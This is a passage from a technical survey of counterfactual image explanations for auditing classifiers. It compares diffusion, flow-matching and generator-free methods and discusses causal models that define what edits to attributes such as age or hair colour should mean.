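They solved this by borrowing gradients from a second classifier, one that its developers had trained to resist adversarial changes. The gradients of such robust classifiers tend to point towards visible changes. Since the aim was still to explain the first classifier, DVCE limits how far the borrowed direction may stray. If the two gradients are within 30° of each other, it uses the robust one. Otherwise it tilts the target classifier's gradient by 30° towards the robust one. Up to scale, the result is

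$$u = \cos 30^\circ \; v + \sin 30^\circ \; w_\perp \approx 0.87\,v + 0.5\,w_\perp$$

where $v$ is the direction of the target classifier's gradient and $w_\perp$ is the direction of the part of the robust gradient perpendicular to it. A small step along $u$ still raises the target classifier's score, because $u$ is only 30° from $v$.

Mathematically, then, the target classifier supplies most of the direction, but its contribution is largely noise, which is why guidance by that classifier alone made no visible change. The visible part of the edit may come mainly from the robust classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) measured the angle between the two classifiers' gradients at 100 steps for each of 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. DVCE was therefore almost always tilting the target classifier's gradient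 toward the robust classifier's, and the paper concluded that one cannot attribute the resulting changes to the target classifier alone. If the edit gives the weevil a long snout, for example, the snout may come from the robust classifier.

Augustin and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people, who found the changes meaningful in 62.0% of DVCE's images, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two older methods. The images were made for a robust classifier, which doesn't need gradients borrowed from another classifier, so the study is weak evidence about edits that use them. Participants rated only 34.7% of DVCE's images as realistic. They rated 52.2% of one older method's images as realistic, but that method's images often looked little like the originals.

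More recent methods do without the second classifier, but what replaces it can also obscure the target classifier's contribution. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the second classifier in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*. They first use a heatmap to choose the region that may change, then follow only the target classifier's gradient within it. In their example, an "Egyptian cat" becomes a "Persian cat" when its fur grows longer and fluffier. However, they prompt their text-to-image diffusion model with the name of the target class, and a model prompted to draw a Persian cat would make the fur longer and fluffier without any classifier. Augustin and colleagues had avoided this problem by choosing a diffusion model with no information about classes.

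Oueslati and colleagues removed the external classifier. Their diffusion model contains a layer that predicts concepts such as "smiling" from the noisy image, and users edit a picture by switching concepts on or off. This avoids the problem of classifying noisy images, but the edits show how the model's own concept layer works, which is of limited help for auditing a separate classifier.

### Diffusion as a filter

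ACE, which the developers of DiME published a year later, starts from an ordinary adversarial attack. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, put the diffusion model between the image and the classifier, and look for the edited image $x'$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{class}}\big(F_\tau(x');\, y'\big) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x)$$

Here $F_\tau$ is a filter that adds noise up to level $\tau$ and then removes it, $y'$ is the target label, and $L_{\text{class}}$ is high when the classifier gives the filtered image another label. The attack changes the pixels of $x'$ in 50 rounds. In each round, ACE filters the image, runs the classifier on the result, and carries the gradient back through the denoising steps to the pixels. For the CelebA faces, the filter uses only 5 of 50 noise levels, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

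The classifier receives only the filtered version of $x'$. If the attack adds static to $x'$, the filter removes most of it, so the static does little to lower the loss. A change that survives the filter, such as a raised corner of the mouth, lowers the loss more. The filter's derivative thus has the same role as the generator's derivative in a search through codes.

But the filter also makes changes unrelated to the intended edit. In an example from the ACE paper, the edit is aimed at a person's smile, but the denoising also alters their hairstyle. A second stage therefore restores the parts that should have stayed the same. ACE compares the edited picture with the original pixel by pixel, marks the areas that differ most, and enlarges them slightly to form a mask. It then repeats the denoising with a method called RePaint. At every step, it keeps the edited version inside the mask and pastes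 in the original outside it, with the right amount of noise for that step, so the finished image is identical to the original outside the mask.

With this mask, nothing outside it can have changed the classifier's answer. However, ACE selects areas by how much they changed, without checking whether the changes matter to the classifier. If the filter gave someone a very different fringe but the classifier responded to a slight change around the eyes, the mask could keep the new fringe and undo the change around the eyes. Luu and colleagues make a similar criticism and therefore fix their region before the edit starts. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) instead derives masks from the classifier's gradients during the edit, which ties the location of the edit to the classifier. The generator can still add other changes within the mask, such as altering the lipstick along with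 the smile.

### Flow matching

The newest methods bring back training with the classifier, but mostly use its labels instead of its gradients. They rely on flow matching, a way of training a flow model without simulating whole paths. The developer picks a starting point $z_0$ and an end point $z_1$, chooses a random point $z$ on or near the straight line between them, and trains a network $v$ to predict the displacement from start to end:

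$$\big\| v(t, z, c) - (z_1 - z_0) \big\|^2$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and $c$ is additional information, such as a label. Following the network's predictions in small steps carries any starting point to a plausible end point.

In *LeapFactual*, the starting points are random noise, the end points are the codes of real images, and $c$ is the label that the classifier gave each image. To edit a picture of an 8 into a 6, the method starts from the picture's code and follows the flow backwards with the label 8 (lifting), then forwards with the label 6 (landing). In practice, it repeats short versions of these two steps many times and checks the classifier's label after each round. Since it needs only this label, the classifier can be a program without usable gradients, or even a person.

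According to a theorem in the paper, a perfectly trained flow loses exactly the information about the class when it lifts an image, so handwriting style should survive while the digit changes. But "information about the class" includes every statistical difference between images with different labels, whether or not the classifier uses it. In the CelebA training pictures, men make up about 6% of the blond people and 48% of the rest. A flow that fully replaced "blond" with "not blond" would have to match these proportions by turning at least 42 of every 100 blond people from women into men, even if the classifier looked only at hair. Short trips that stop when the label flips make smaller changes, but they follow the same flow.

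*LeapFactual* also raises a problem with stopping as soon as the classifier's answer flips. The learned decision boundary, where that answer changes, need not coincide with the true one, where the correct label changes. An edited 8 may cross only the learned boundary, so that the classifier labels it 6 even though it lacks the features of a real 6. For such cases, the method has an optional stage called injection, which makes the landing slightly longer than the lifting, so that each landing adds more features of the target class than the preceding lifting removed.

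In an experiment with photographs of galaxies, researchers trained a classifier on a fifth of the data, and it was right 81.1% of the time. They then made counterfactuals from those training images, labelled each with its target class, and retrained the classifier with them included. Ordinary counterfactuals lowered its accuracy to 79.7%, while those with injection raised it to 82.4%. Training on all the real photographs gave 85.3%. The counterfactuals with injection therefore seem to be better examples of their target class than the ordinary ones.

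Injection improves counterfactuals for use as training data, but it can be a drawback in an audit. The classifier gets pictures between the two boundaries wrong, such as one of a bearded blond man that it labels "not blond". Injection moves the edit away from this region by adding features that the classifier did not need, and these may hide the beard's role. An auditor would benefit from keeping both the image from just after the flip and the final one.

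*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow that leads directly from images of one class to images of another, without noise. It groups the training images by the classifier's predicted labels and pairs each source image with the most similar image of the target class in a random batch. The network learns the displacement between the two, given both labels. A further loss penalises the network if the classifier does not assign the target label to the image after a small step along the predicted path. After training, an edit takes 40 steps and needs no gradients.

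The method has so far been applied only to small images, specifically handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. On CIFAR-10, the classifier gave every edited image the target label. When Sevellec and colleagues removed the loss that involves the classifier, 68.9% of edits still succeeded. The classifier had still been used to sort the training images, but it labels 94.8% of test images correctly, so the true labels would have produced nearly the same groups. Most of these edits would probably have succeeded with a generator trained on the dataset's labels, without the classifier.

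They also replaced the classifier with an impaired version of the same network, with only 86.3% accuracy. All the edits again reached the target label, and a standard measure of their distance from real images of the target class rose only from 62.5 to 64.0. Two quite different sets of edits could score similarly on this measure, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that the data shape these pictures more than the classifier does.

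Sevellec and colleagues recorded the classifier's prediction along the path from the original to the edited image. In most of their examples, the prediction changed early, and the remaining steps made the image a more convincing example of the new class. Someone who compares only the first and last images sees all these changes together, including the many made after the prediction changed.

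## The argument against explaining a classifier through a generator

GANs, diffusion models and flows are neural networks too, and their weights are as hard to interpret as a classifier's. An auditor who edits images with one has two opaque systems to account for. This is Kelly and colleagues' main objection to generative counterfactuals. The auditor can't tell from an edited scan alone whether the visible changes reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator learned about scans in general, or a quirk of the search.

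### A warning from feature visualization

The worry is older than most generative counterfactual methods and comes from feature visualization, a technique for finding what a single neuron responds to. Researchers start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the neuron's activity. Without further constraints, the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns, which *Feature Visualization* (2017) relates to adversarial examples. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) had dealt with these patterns by searching through the codes of an image generator, much as Dombrowski and colleagues later did for counterfactuals.

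*Feature Visualization* orders the remedies from weak to strong. Those at the weak end slightly blur or rotate the image at each step, while those at the strong end replace optimization with a search through real photographs for ones that activate the neuron. Learned generators are close to the strong end. They produce the most photorealistic pictures, but viewers may be unable to tell which details reflect the neuron and which the generator added.

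Optimization is meant to separate what a neuron responds to from what merely appears alongside it, so it matters how strongly the search is constrained. Photographs of dogs contain both ears and noses, so a neuron that responds only to ears will also be active on pictures that contain noses. A weakly constrained search for an image that activates this neuron need not add a nose, but a generator trained on photographs of dogs will tend to add one. The better the generator has learned those photographs, the more its pictures share their misleading correlations.

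### Checking a generator's edits against the classifier

In *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (2023), White, Ngan and colleagues measured how well a GAN's changes match what a classifier responds to. They used the GAN to turn chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs into healthy-looking ones, and marked the regions where the two versions differed. They then copied up to four regions at a time from the healthy-looking version into the original, and ran the classifier on every resulting image.

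In one of White and colleagues' examples, the GAN visibly changed four regions, two of which were irrelevant to the classifier. Regions that the GAN changed only faintly were often important, so the researchers had to add these to their list of candidates. The GAN also altered parts of the X-ray outside the lungs, which they restored from the original.

Kelly and colleagues are therefore right that a generator's edit can mislead a viewer in both directions. But White and colleagues discovered this using the generator's own images, which suggests that an auditor can detect much of the contamination without giving up the generator. Doing so takes some work, because replacing a single region flipped only 17% of their X-rays to "healthy". In one X-ray, replacing either of two regions left the classifier's confidence unchanged, while replacing both lowered it from about 1 to 0.43.

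The check is harder when errors build up over many edits. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) warn in *V-CECE* that a diffusion model may add a blob that looks like a bus, leading viewers to conclude that the classifier responded to a bus. In their experiments, a diffusion model changed one named object at a time in driving scenes until a classifier switched from "stop" to "move". In one scene, the first edit removed the car that blocked the road, but a convolutional classifier switched only after six edits. By then the pavement and a building were also gone, and a halo had appeared.

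On average, this classifier needed 5.2 edits where volunteers thought 2.2 should have been enough. Spanos and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the classifier does not work with human concepts. They may be right, but the volunteers found only 60% of its final images free of visible errors, so the classifier could also have responded to the accumulated errors.

### Faithful and plausible counterfactuals

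Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* why a changed label is not enough to determine which edit best explains a classifier. They used three methods to alter a handwritten 9 so that a digit classifier would label it 7. The first result was almost indistinguishable from the original, and the second looked like an adversarial example. The third came from a search through an autoencoder's codes and looked much more like a 7. The classifier labeled all three as 7 with high confidence.

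They call a counterfactual plausible if it resembles real images of the target class, and faithful if it resembles what the classifier has learned about that class. To find out what the classifier has learned, they use it as a crude generator. Starting from random pixels, they repeatedly adjust the image to raise the classifier's score for 7 and add a little noise. They measure how unfaithful a counterfactual is by its average distance from the resulting samples.

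Their own search method uses no separate generator. It favours images that the classifier scores highly and is certain about, so the result should look realistic only if the classifier has learned what real 7s look like. A realistic result is therefore evidence about what the classifier has learned. A separate generator can make images realistic whatever the classifier has learned. This fits the result of Sevellec and colleagues, whose edits scored almost as well when they substituted an impaired classifier.

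The gradients of ordinary classifiers point mostly off the data manifold, so samples drawn from such a classifier may well look like static. If so, a counterfactual that is faithful by this definition would also look like static, and it would not support any claim about which attributes the classifier depends on.

### Counterfactuals in the classifier's own feature space

*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the generator a smaller role. In many classifiers, a series of layers turns the image into a list of features $z$, and a last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of those features. The boundary between two labels is therefore flat in feature space, and simple geometry gives the nearest point on the other side.

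Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats this boundary as a mirror and moves the features straight towards their reflection:

$$z_k = z - 2k\,(w^\top z + b)\,w$$

Here $w$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, scaled to length 1, $b$ fixes the boundary's position, and $k$ runs from 0 to 1. In an invented example with two features, an image might have $z = (-2, -1)$, with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 0$. At $k = 0$, $w^\top z = -2$ and the image has the original label. At $k = 0.5$ the features are $(-0.8, 0.6)$, exactly on the boundary. At $k = 1$ they are $(0.4, 2.2)$, where $w^\top z = 2$ and the classifier is as confident in the new label as it was in the original.

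No generator has had any influence up to this point. But people cannot look at a list of features, so Chowdhury and colleagues train a decoder to turn it into an image. They reward the decoder for images that a discriminator classifies as real and from which the classifier computes the intended features. At first they also penalized differences from the original image, but the decoder then added imperceptible noise that changed the label. They replaced this penalty with one that keeps the distances between images in proportion to the distances between their features.

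The decoder does what it was trained to do. The classifier's confidence in the decoded images differs from the intended confidence by less than 3 percentage points on average. However, many different images can have the same features. If a classifier doesn't use eyebrows, its features need not contain any information about them, in which case the decoder has to base the eyebrows it generates on something other than the features.

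Chowdhury and colleagues ran into this problem with larger images, which came out blurry. They added connections that carry fine detail from the original photograph to the decoder, and a mask that confines changes to areas the classifier associates with either label. On a classifier for slightly open mouths, the method succeeded on 94% of faces with the mask and 78% without it. Without the mask, the changes also spread over the whole image. So even though the classifier determines where the counterfactual lies among its features, much of what people see still depends on the decoder's design.

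Just past the boundary, the images of handwritten digits show small, sensible changes to the strokes. For blood cells and most of the clothing pairs, Chowdhury and colleagues judged the images there to be adversarial examples, and meaningful changes appeared only further towards the reflection. The exception among the clothing pairs was a T-shirt that gained sleeves and became a pullover. Even a counterfactual defined entirely by the classifier's own boundary can therefore show no meaningful change, and making the change meaningful requires altering the image more than is needed to cross the boundary.

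### The pixels that suffice for a label

Kelly and colleagues do without a generator or decoder altogether. Their method builds on ReX, a tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, developed to find the pixels that a classifier needs for its answer. ReX covers parts of an image with a fixed masking value, usually black. Write $x_S$ for the image $x$ with every pixel outside the set $S$ masked, and $N$ for the classifier. Then $S$ is a minimal sufficient pixel set if

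$$N(x_S) = N(x) \quad\text{and}\quad N(x_{S'}) \neq N(x) \;\text{ for every smaller set } S' \subset S$$

The visible pixels are enough to produce the original label, and none of them is redundant. A stricter version, the complete explanation, also requires that masking these pixels in the original image changes its label.

A picture of 128 by 128 pixels has $2^{16{,}384}$ possible sets, so ReX has to approximate:

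1. It divides the image into four parts, masks every combination of them, and records which combinations keep the label.
2. It gives each part a degree of responsibility. In the example in *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that suffices by itself gets 1, and if the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each gets 1/5.
3. It divides the parts that mattered into smaller ones and repeats the test, then starts again from other random divisions.
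4. It ranks the pixels by responsibility and adds them in that order until the classifier returns the original label.

The resulting sets average 3% to 5% of the image. For one photograph of a ladybug, less than 1% was enough.

All of this evidence comes from running the classifier, but masked pictures are off-manifold too. A photograph with 95% of its area blacked out resembles nothing in the training data, and *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), a study that uses ReX, treats such pictures as out of distribution. It also proposes using the size of the pixel set to indicate how well a classifier handles them. White and colleagues object to black patches for the same reason. The masking value also matters, since a black mask barely changes dark pixels and so can hardly reveal that a dark area is important.

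Chockler and colleagues defend masking as a legitimate intervention. Covering some pixels of an image doesn't change the others, just as someone stepping in front of a camera doesn't change the rest of the scene. This is a good reason to treat pixels as separate causes, but it doesn't show that a classifier handles an almost entirely black image the way it handles a complete one.

### Counterfactuals without a generator

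A scan that the classifier labels "healthy" contains no tumour pixels for ReX to find. Kelly and colleagues therefore take their evidence from scans that it labels "diseased":

1. They run ReX on the diseased scans in advance and store the results.
2. For a given healthy scan, they find the diseased scan with the smallest pixel-by-pixel distance.
3. They list the brightness values of the pixels in that scan's explanation, without duplicates and in order.
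4. They place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the point where the explanation was centred in the diseased one. A clinician could also choose the location.
5. They move each pixel in the rectangle towards the nearest value on the list, a step at a time, and run the classifier after every step.
6. If the label has not changed by the time the scan reaches a set distance from the original, they try a larger rectangle. Once it changes, they can smooth the edges.

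Once the stored explanations are fixed, the same scan always gives the same result, and an auditor can trace every altered pixel to the list it came from. But the list records only the brightness values, not their arrangement. ReX showed that certain pixels, in their original places and surrounded by black, were enough for the label "diseased", but not that a rectangle of similar brightness in another patient's scan would have the same effect, or for the same reason. So this method has its own biases, such as a bias toward rectangles, though they are much easier to see than a generator's.

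Kelly and colleagues tested the method on two existing classifiers. They used every available image that the classifier had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly, which gave 560 brain MRI images and 277 photographs of skin lesions. For comparison, they trained a GAN method and a diffusion method, and also pasted the stored explanation of the nearest diseased image onto the healthy one. They counted a counterfactual as a success if it changed the label and stayed within a given distance of the original.

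They measured distance in several ways. LPIPS compares images through a neural network's internal features and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. SSIM compares the local structure of two images, and is subtracted from 1 to give a distance. With complete explanations, their method succeeded on 85% of the brain images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 or an SSIM distance of 0.2, and on 67% of the skin lesions within an LPIPS distance of 0.48 or an SSIM distance of 0.21. The GAN and the diffusion model did worse at these limits. With looser limits, both overtook it on the skin lesions, as did simple pasting, which sometimes replaced the entire lesion.

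In the most striking result, Kelly and colleagues measured the distances between different patients' images before and after editing and found that the GAN's outputs were far more alike than the originals. The GAN seems to have learned one pattern that the classifier labels as diseased and turned nearly every image into it. An auditor looking at these images would learn about that pattern but very little about any particular patient's scan.

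This is a real example of the contamination they warn about, but it is weak evidence about generators in general. The diffusion model showed a similar tendency on the skin lesions but the opposite one on the brain scans, where its outputs differed more than the originals. Kelly and colleagues also trained both generators with the published code's default settings. On the brain scans, the pixel distance between the GAN's edits and their originals was greater than the distance between 99% of pairs of images in the dataset, so the GAN had not learned to edit brain scans at all. The dataset covers only 110 patients, and a hospital might well end up with such a GAN, so the result is a fair warning about careless use, but a tuned generator could do much better.

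Methods also score better in Kelly and colleagues' comparison when their edits stay close to the original image, which Kelly and colleagues' own search controls at every step. Closeness doesn't show that an edit is faithful to the classifier. Of the 9s that Altmeyer and colleagues turned into 7s, the one closest to the original was nearly indistinguishable from it. Chowdhury and colleagues found that two older methods often had the best scores for closeness, and suspected that these methods were producing adversarial examples. An ordinary adversarial attack would probably have done very well in the comparison, but Kelly and colleagues did not include one.

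Kelly and colleagues might not mind this objection, because they count any small change that makes a classifier report disease as a finding, and that requires only a claim about the pair of images. To make a claim about an attribute, such as "the classifier takes bright patches for tumours", one would need to rule out that the edit works as an adversarial pattern and have people who recognize the attribute. Kelly and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find the images useful.

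### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers had already argued about whether to test a model on unrealistic inputs in work on dividing credit for a prediction among its inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, from game theory. It involves revealing the inputs to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the expected output changes when a given input is revealed. It is hard to decide what to assume about the inputs that are still hidden.

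One can average over the values they take in real cases that share the revealed inputs (the observational version), or over the values they take in the whole dataset, whatever has been revealed (the interventional version). Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two on a model that uses only one of its two inputs. Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 for a beard and 0 otherwise, and ignores hair colour. In its data, half of the people have both a beard and dark hair, and the other half have neither. For a person with both, the expected outputs are:

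| Revealed so far | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Beard | 1 | 1 |
| Dark hair | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the observational version, dark hair raises the expected output by 1/2 if it is revealed first and adds nothing if it is revealed second. Its average credit is therefore 1/4, even though the classifier ignores it. In the interventional version, its credit is zero.

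Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is correct, because an explanation of a program concerns how its output depends on its inputs, not how beards and hair colour are related in the world. They accept that the calculation runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a beard with light hair. On this view, a test input is not flawed for being off-manifold.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational methods depends on what one wants to know. They trained a model on real loans to predict default, then replaced each applicant's inputs with average values, starting with those ranked most important. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the observational one. In a second test, they simulated a drug response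 that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because the model used only single genes from correlated groups.

The interventional version is "true to the model" and the observational one is "true to the data". Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for most explanations, which seem to include audits of image classifiers. A generator tends to be true to the data, for example by darkening the hair while adding a beard.

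There is also a strong case against off-manifold explanations. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reports experiments against them, and the bank that Anders and colleagues imagined illustrates the problem. Its altered model weights gender by 0.9, income by 400.1 and taxes by −1,000, with taxes always 0.4 times income. In a linear model, the interventional credit of an input is its weight times its distance from the average. For a man who earns 18 units more than average, where half of the applicants are women, gender gets 0.9, income gets 7,201.8 and taxes get −7,200. These figures describe the bank's formula correctly, but they make gender look negligible. Income and taxes together add only 1.8 for any real applicant with that income. The question is still open in practice. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the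 choice substantially affects the resulting credits, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both versions.

The argument of Janzing and colleagues supports less for images than it first seems to, because it concerns a program's inputs, and an image classifier's inputs are pixels. Anyone can set pixels independently, but a beard is not an input. Adding one while leaving the hair blond requires changing thousands of pixels together so that the result still looks like a man with a beard. A generator trained on CelebA may not readily produce such a face, but a mask or a rectangle of copied brightness values cannot produce it at all.

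Chen and colleagues point out that the conflict disappears when the inputs are independent, because one can then change any of them without creating an impossible case. They suggest expressing a model's inputs through independent underlying factors. For photographs of faces, these factors would have to be something like age, sex and hair colour, and the training images alone do not show which of them influence the others.

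## The argument that attribute edits need a causal model of the scene

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a classifier would have scored a photograph of a young, brown-haired woman had she been old. Ageing turns hair grey, so an edit that adds wrinkles but leaves her hair brown may not show how she would have looked. The old people in the training photographs may also be mostly men, but ageing doesn't turn women into men, so the edit should leave her sex unchanged. The photographs alone don't show that ageing causes grey hair, or that the link between age and sex comes from who was included in the dataset.

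Any edit to one attribute, even one that changes as little as possible, relies on an assumption about what affects what. Making a woman look older but keeping her hair brown amounts to assuming that age has no effect on hair, while letting everything shift along with age, as a generator tends to do, amounts to assuming that age affects sex. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) therefore starts from an explicit causal model. On this view, "what if this attribute had been different?" has no answer until someone specifies how the attributes affect each other.

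### Structural causal models of images

A structural causal model has one equation for each attribute and one for the image. A small model of faces might be:

$$\text{age} = u_A,\quad \text{sex} = u_S,\quad \text{hair} = h(\text{age}, u_H),\quad \text{image} = g(\text{age}, \text{sex}, \text{hair}, u_I)$$

Each $u$ stands for influences the model doesn't explain, such as lighting or the genes that determine when someone goes grey. The terms $u_A$ and $u_S$ may be correlated, since a dataset can include many old men, but neither age nor sex appears in the other's equation. Intervening on age means replacing its equation with "age = old" and keeping the others, which can change the person's hair but not their sex.

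Judea Pearl's procedure for applying such a model to a single case has three steps. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, implement it for images in a system called ImageCFGen:

1. Abduction infers the unexplained part of the photograph. An encoder $E$ turns the photograph $x$ and its attributes $a$ into a code for everything that the attributes leave open, such as pose or the shape of the face.
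2. Action sets the chosen attribute to its new value and cuts its dependence on its own causes.
3. Prediction recalculates every attribute that the change affects, which gives a new list $a_c$. A generator $G$ then draws the image from the old code and the new list.

In one line, the counterfactual is

$$x_c = G(E(x,a),\, a_c)$$

Abduction makes the result a picture of this woman rather than of some other old woman. Abduction is imperfect in practice, so Dash and colleagues compare the classifier's output on $x_c$ with its output on $G(E(x,a), a)$, the reconstruction of the unedited photograph. Otherwise they might mistake an effect of poor reconstruction for an effect of the edit.

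One audit used generated counterfactuals to test a classifier trained on CelebA's "attractive" label. It measured bias as the share of faces that an edit flipped to "attractive" minus the share that it flipped the other way. Black hair alone gave 0.018, while black hair with pale skin gave 0.158. These edits rest on the assumption that none of the attributes affects another, while the age edits rest on the assumption that age affects grey hair, receding hairlines and glasses. Making people old gave −0.136, and making them young gave 0.087.

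They didn't edit the attribute "male", because they saw no way to model its effects without building in social conventions. An earlier causal model had an arrow from gender to smiling, which they call problematic. Testing for sex bias is perhaps the most obvious use of such a tool, but an auditor would first have to decide how to model the effects of "male".

### Why the data do not determine the answer

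Dash and colleagues prove that ImageCFGen produces valid counterfactuals if the causal diagram is right, the components are optimal, and the data determine the equations uniquely. Pan and Bareinboim prove that the last condition does not hold in general.

One of their theorems shows that images and attribute labels alone, even in unlimited supply, almost never determine what the counterfactual image would be. Suppose a dataset contains many old men and young women. In one model of the data, the correlation comes from who was photographed. In another, ageing changes some people's sex, with exactly the probabilities needed to give the same correlation. Both models produce the same labelled photographs equally often, so no training procedure can choose between them using the photographs alone. But they imply different things about whether making a young woman older could change her sex. Ruling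 out the second model requires knowing that ageing doesn't change a person's sex, and the dataset can't establish that.

The other theorem says that the answer remains undetermined even for an auditor who has the correct causal diagram. Part of the trouble is that nobody has labelled every attribute, and the diagram doesn't say how unlabelled ones, such as wrinkles, combine with the rest to form the image. But the problem also affects labelled attributes. In Pan and Bareinboim's example, 20% of young men and 40% of old men have grey hair, and age affects hair. Take 100 young men, of whom 20 are grey. If all of them were old, 40 would be grey, but the data do not show which 40:

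| If the 100 men were old | Grey among the 20 already grey | Grey among the other 80 | Chance that one of the 80 turns grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey hair never reverses | 20 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Hair when old is unrelated to hair when young | 8 | 32 | 0.40 |
| Grey hair always reverses | 0 | 40 | 0.50 |

All three rows fit the same data and the same diagram. The middle row is the "true" model that Pan and Bareinboim invented, in which 12 of the 20 grey-haired men would lose their grey by getting older. Ageing doesn't reverse greying, and adding that fact as an assumption gives exactly 0.25, which makes it more useful here than any number of additional photographs.

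Pan and Bareinboim offer an interval instead of an exact answer. The user lists the attributes that the edit must handle correctly. A generator is acceptable if it reproduces the data and its results for those attributes lie within the narrowest interval that the data and the causal diagram allow. If the list contains only age and sex, the interval shrinks to a point, because the edit must not change a man's sex. If the list also contains hair, a young man without grey hair must turn grey with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. A generator that never changes the hair is unacceptable because it gives a probability of 0.

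They prove that any generator that is consistent with the diagram and fits the data meets this standard, and they built one. They tested it on coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top, in a dataset where higher digits tend to be red and are less likely to have the bar. When someone changes a red 3 with a bar into a 6, the digit should stay red and lose its bar with probability at least 0.66. Their generator met this requirement, but three other methods did not. One of the three kept the colour but never removed a bar, as if the digit had no effect on the bar.

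The standard is fairly loose, however. Two generators could both meet it even if one gave the young man a 25% chance of grey hair and the other gave him a 50% chance.

### Total and direct effects

Suppose a classifier adds 2 to its score for grey hair and otherwise ignores age, and that setting a person's age to "old" makes their hair grey with probability 0.6. If the edit lets the hair change with age, the score rises by $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ on average, which is the total effect of age. If the edit holds the hair fixed, the score doesn't change, so the direct effect is 0.

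Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. People who will be subject to this classifier as they age have reason to care about the 1.2. A developer who wants to know which features the classifier uses needs the 0, and without it might spend a long time looking for a sensitivity to wrinkles that doesn't exist. The −0.136 that Dash and colleagues found for age is a total effect. It may come from grey hair, hairlines, glasses or something else about old faces, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

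Uncertainty about hair also makes a total effect uncertain. With Pan and Bareinboim's figures, making a young man without grey hair old would raise this classifier's score by somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0 on average. The average over all 100 young men is certain, though, because every row of the table has 40 grey men instead of 20, so the score rises by $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. An auditor therefore needs less causal knowledge to make a claim about a population than about one photograph, although the calculation still assumes that nothing outside the diagram affects both age and hair.

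### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define an average of this kind. For an attribute $C$ that is present (1) or absent (0), it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

where $f(I)$ is the classifier's output on an image and $do$ means setting the attribute by intervention rather than selecting images that happen to have it. They assume that one can change $C$ and leave the other attributes as they are, so this is a direct effect.

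The first test used pictures of a single coloured bar and a network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Recolouring the bars exactly showed that the network didn't use colour. TCAV, a method that tests for concepts in a network's internal features, nevertheless gave colour its highest possible score.

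With real photographs nobody can make the exact edit, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder that takes the attribute as an input. They used it either to generate both images of a pair from one random code, or to encode an existing image and generate a version with the attribute flipped. They tested both approaches on the bars and on photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted a cut-out object:

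| Training data | True effect | Generated pairs | Edits of existing images | Unedited groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red: 99% of horizontal bars, 1% of vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Red: 99% of horizontal bars, 50% of vertical | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Object: 99% of bathrooms, 1% of showers | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

Comparing unedited groups overstated the effect in every case, as one would expect when the attribute and label are correlated. The generated pairs estimated it well. Editing existing images, which is how most audits use a generator, recovered about half of the effect in two cases and almost none in the third, so an audit that measures a small effect this way could easily be missing a large one.

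An average can also hide effects that run in only one direction. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) split it into two probabilities. Necessity is the chance that an image with the attribute and a positive label loses that label when the attribute changes. Sufficiency is the chance that an image without the attribute and with a negative label gains the positive label when the attribute is added. Their edits allow other attributes to change along with the intended one, which they consider more realistic. But they learn these changes from associations among generated images and their predicted attributes. Associations alone cannot distinguish attributes that the intended one affects from those that merely occur with it. The resulting scores may therefore measure neither total effects nor direct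 ones.

### Three axioms for counterfactual images

Nobody can photograph the old woman that a young woman would have been, so there is no correct image to compare an edit with. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, instead test properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. Write $f(x, a, a')$ for the edit that takes an image $x$ from attributes $a$ to attributes $a'$:

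- Effectiveness: the edited image has the attributes $a'$.
- Composition: an edit that changes nothing returns the original, so $f(x,a,a) = x$.
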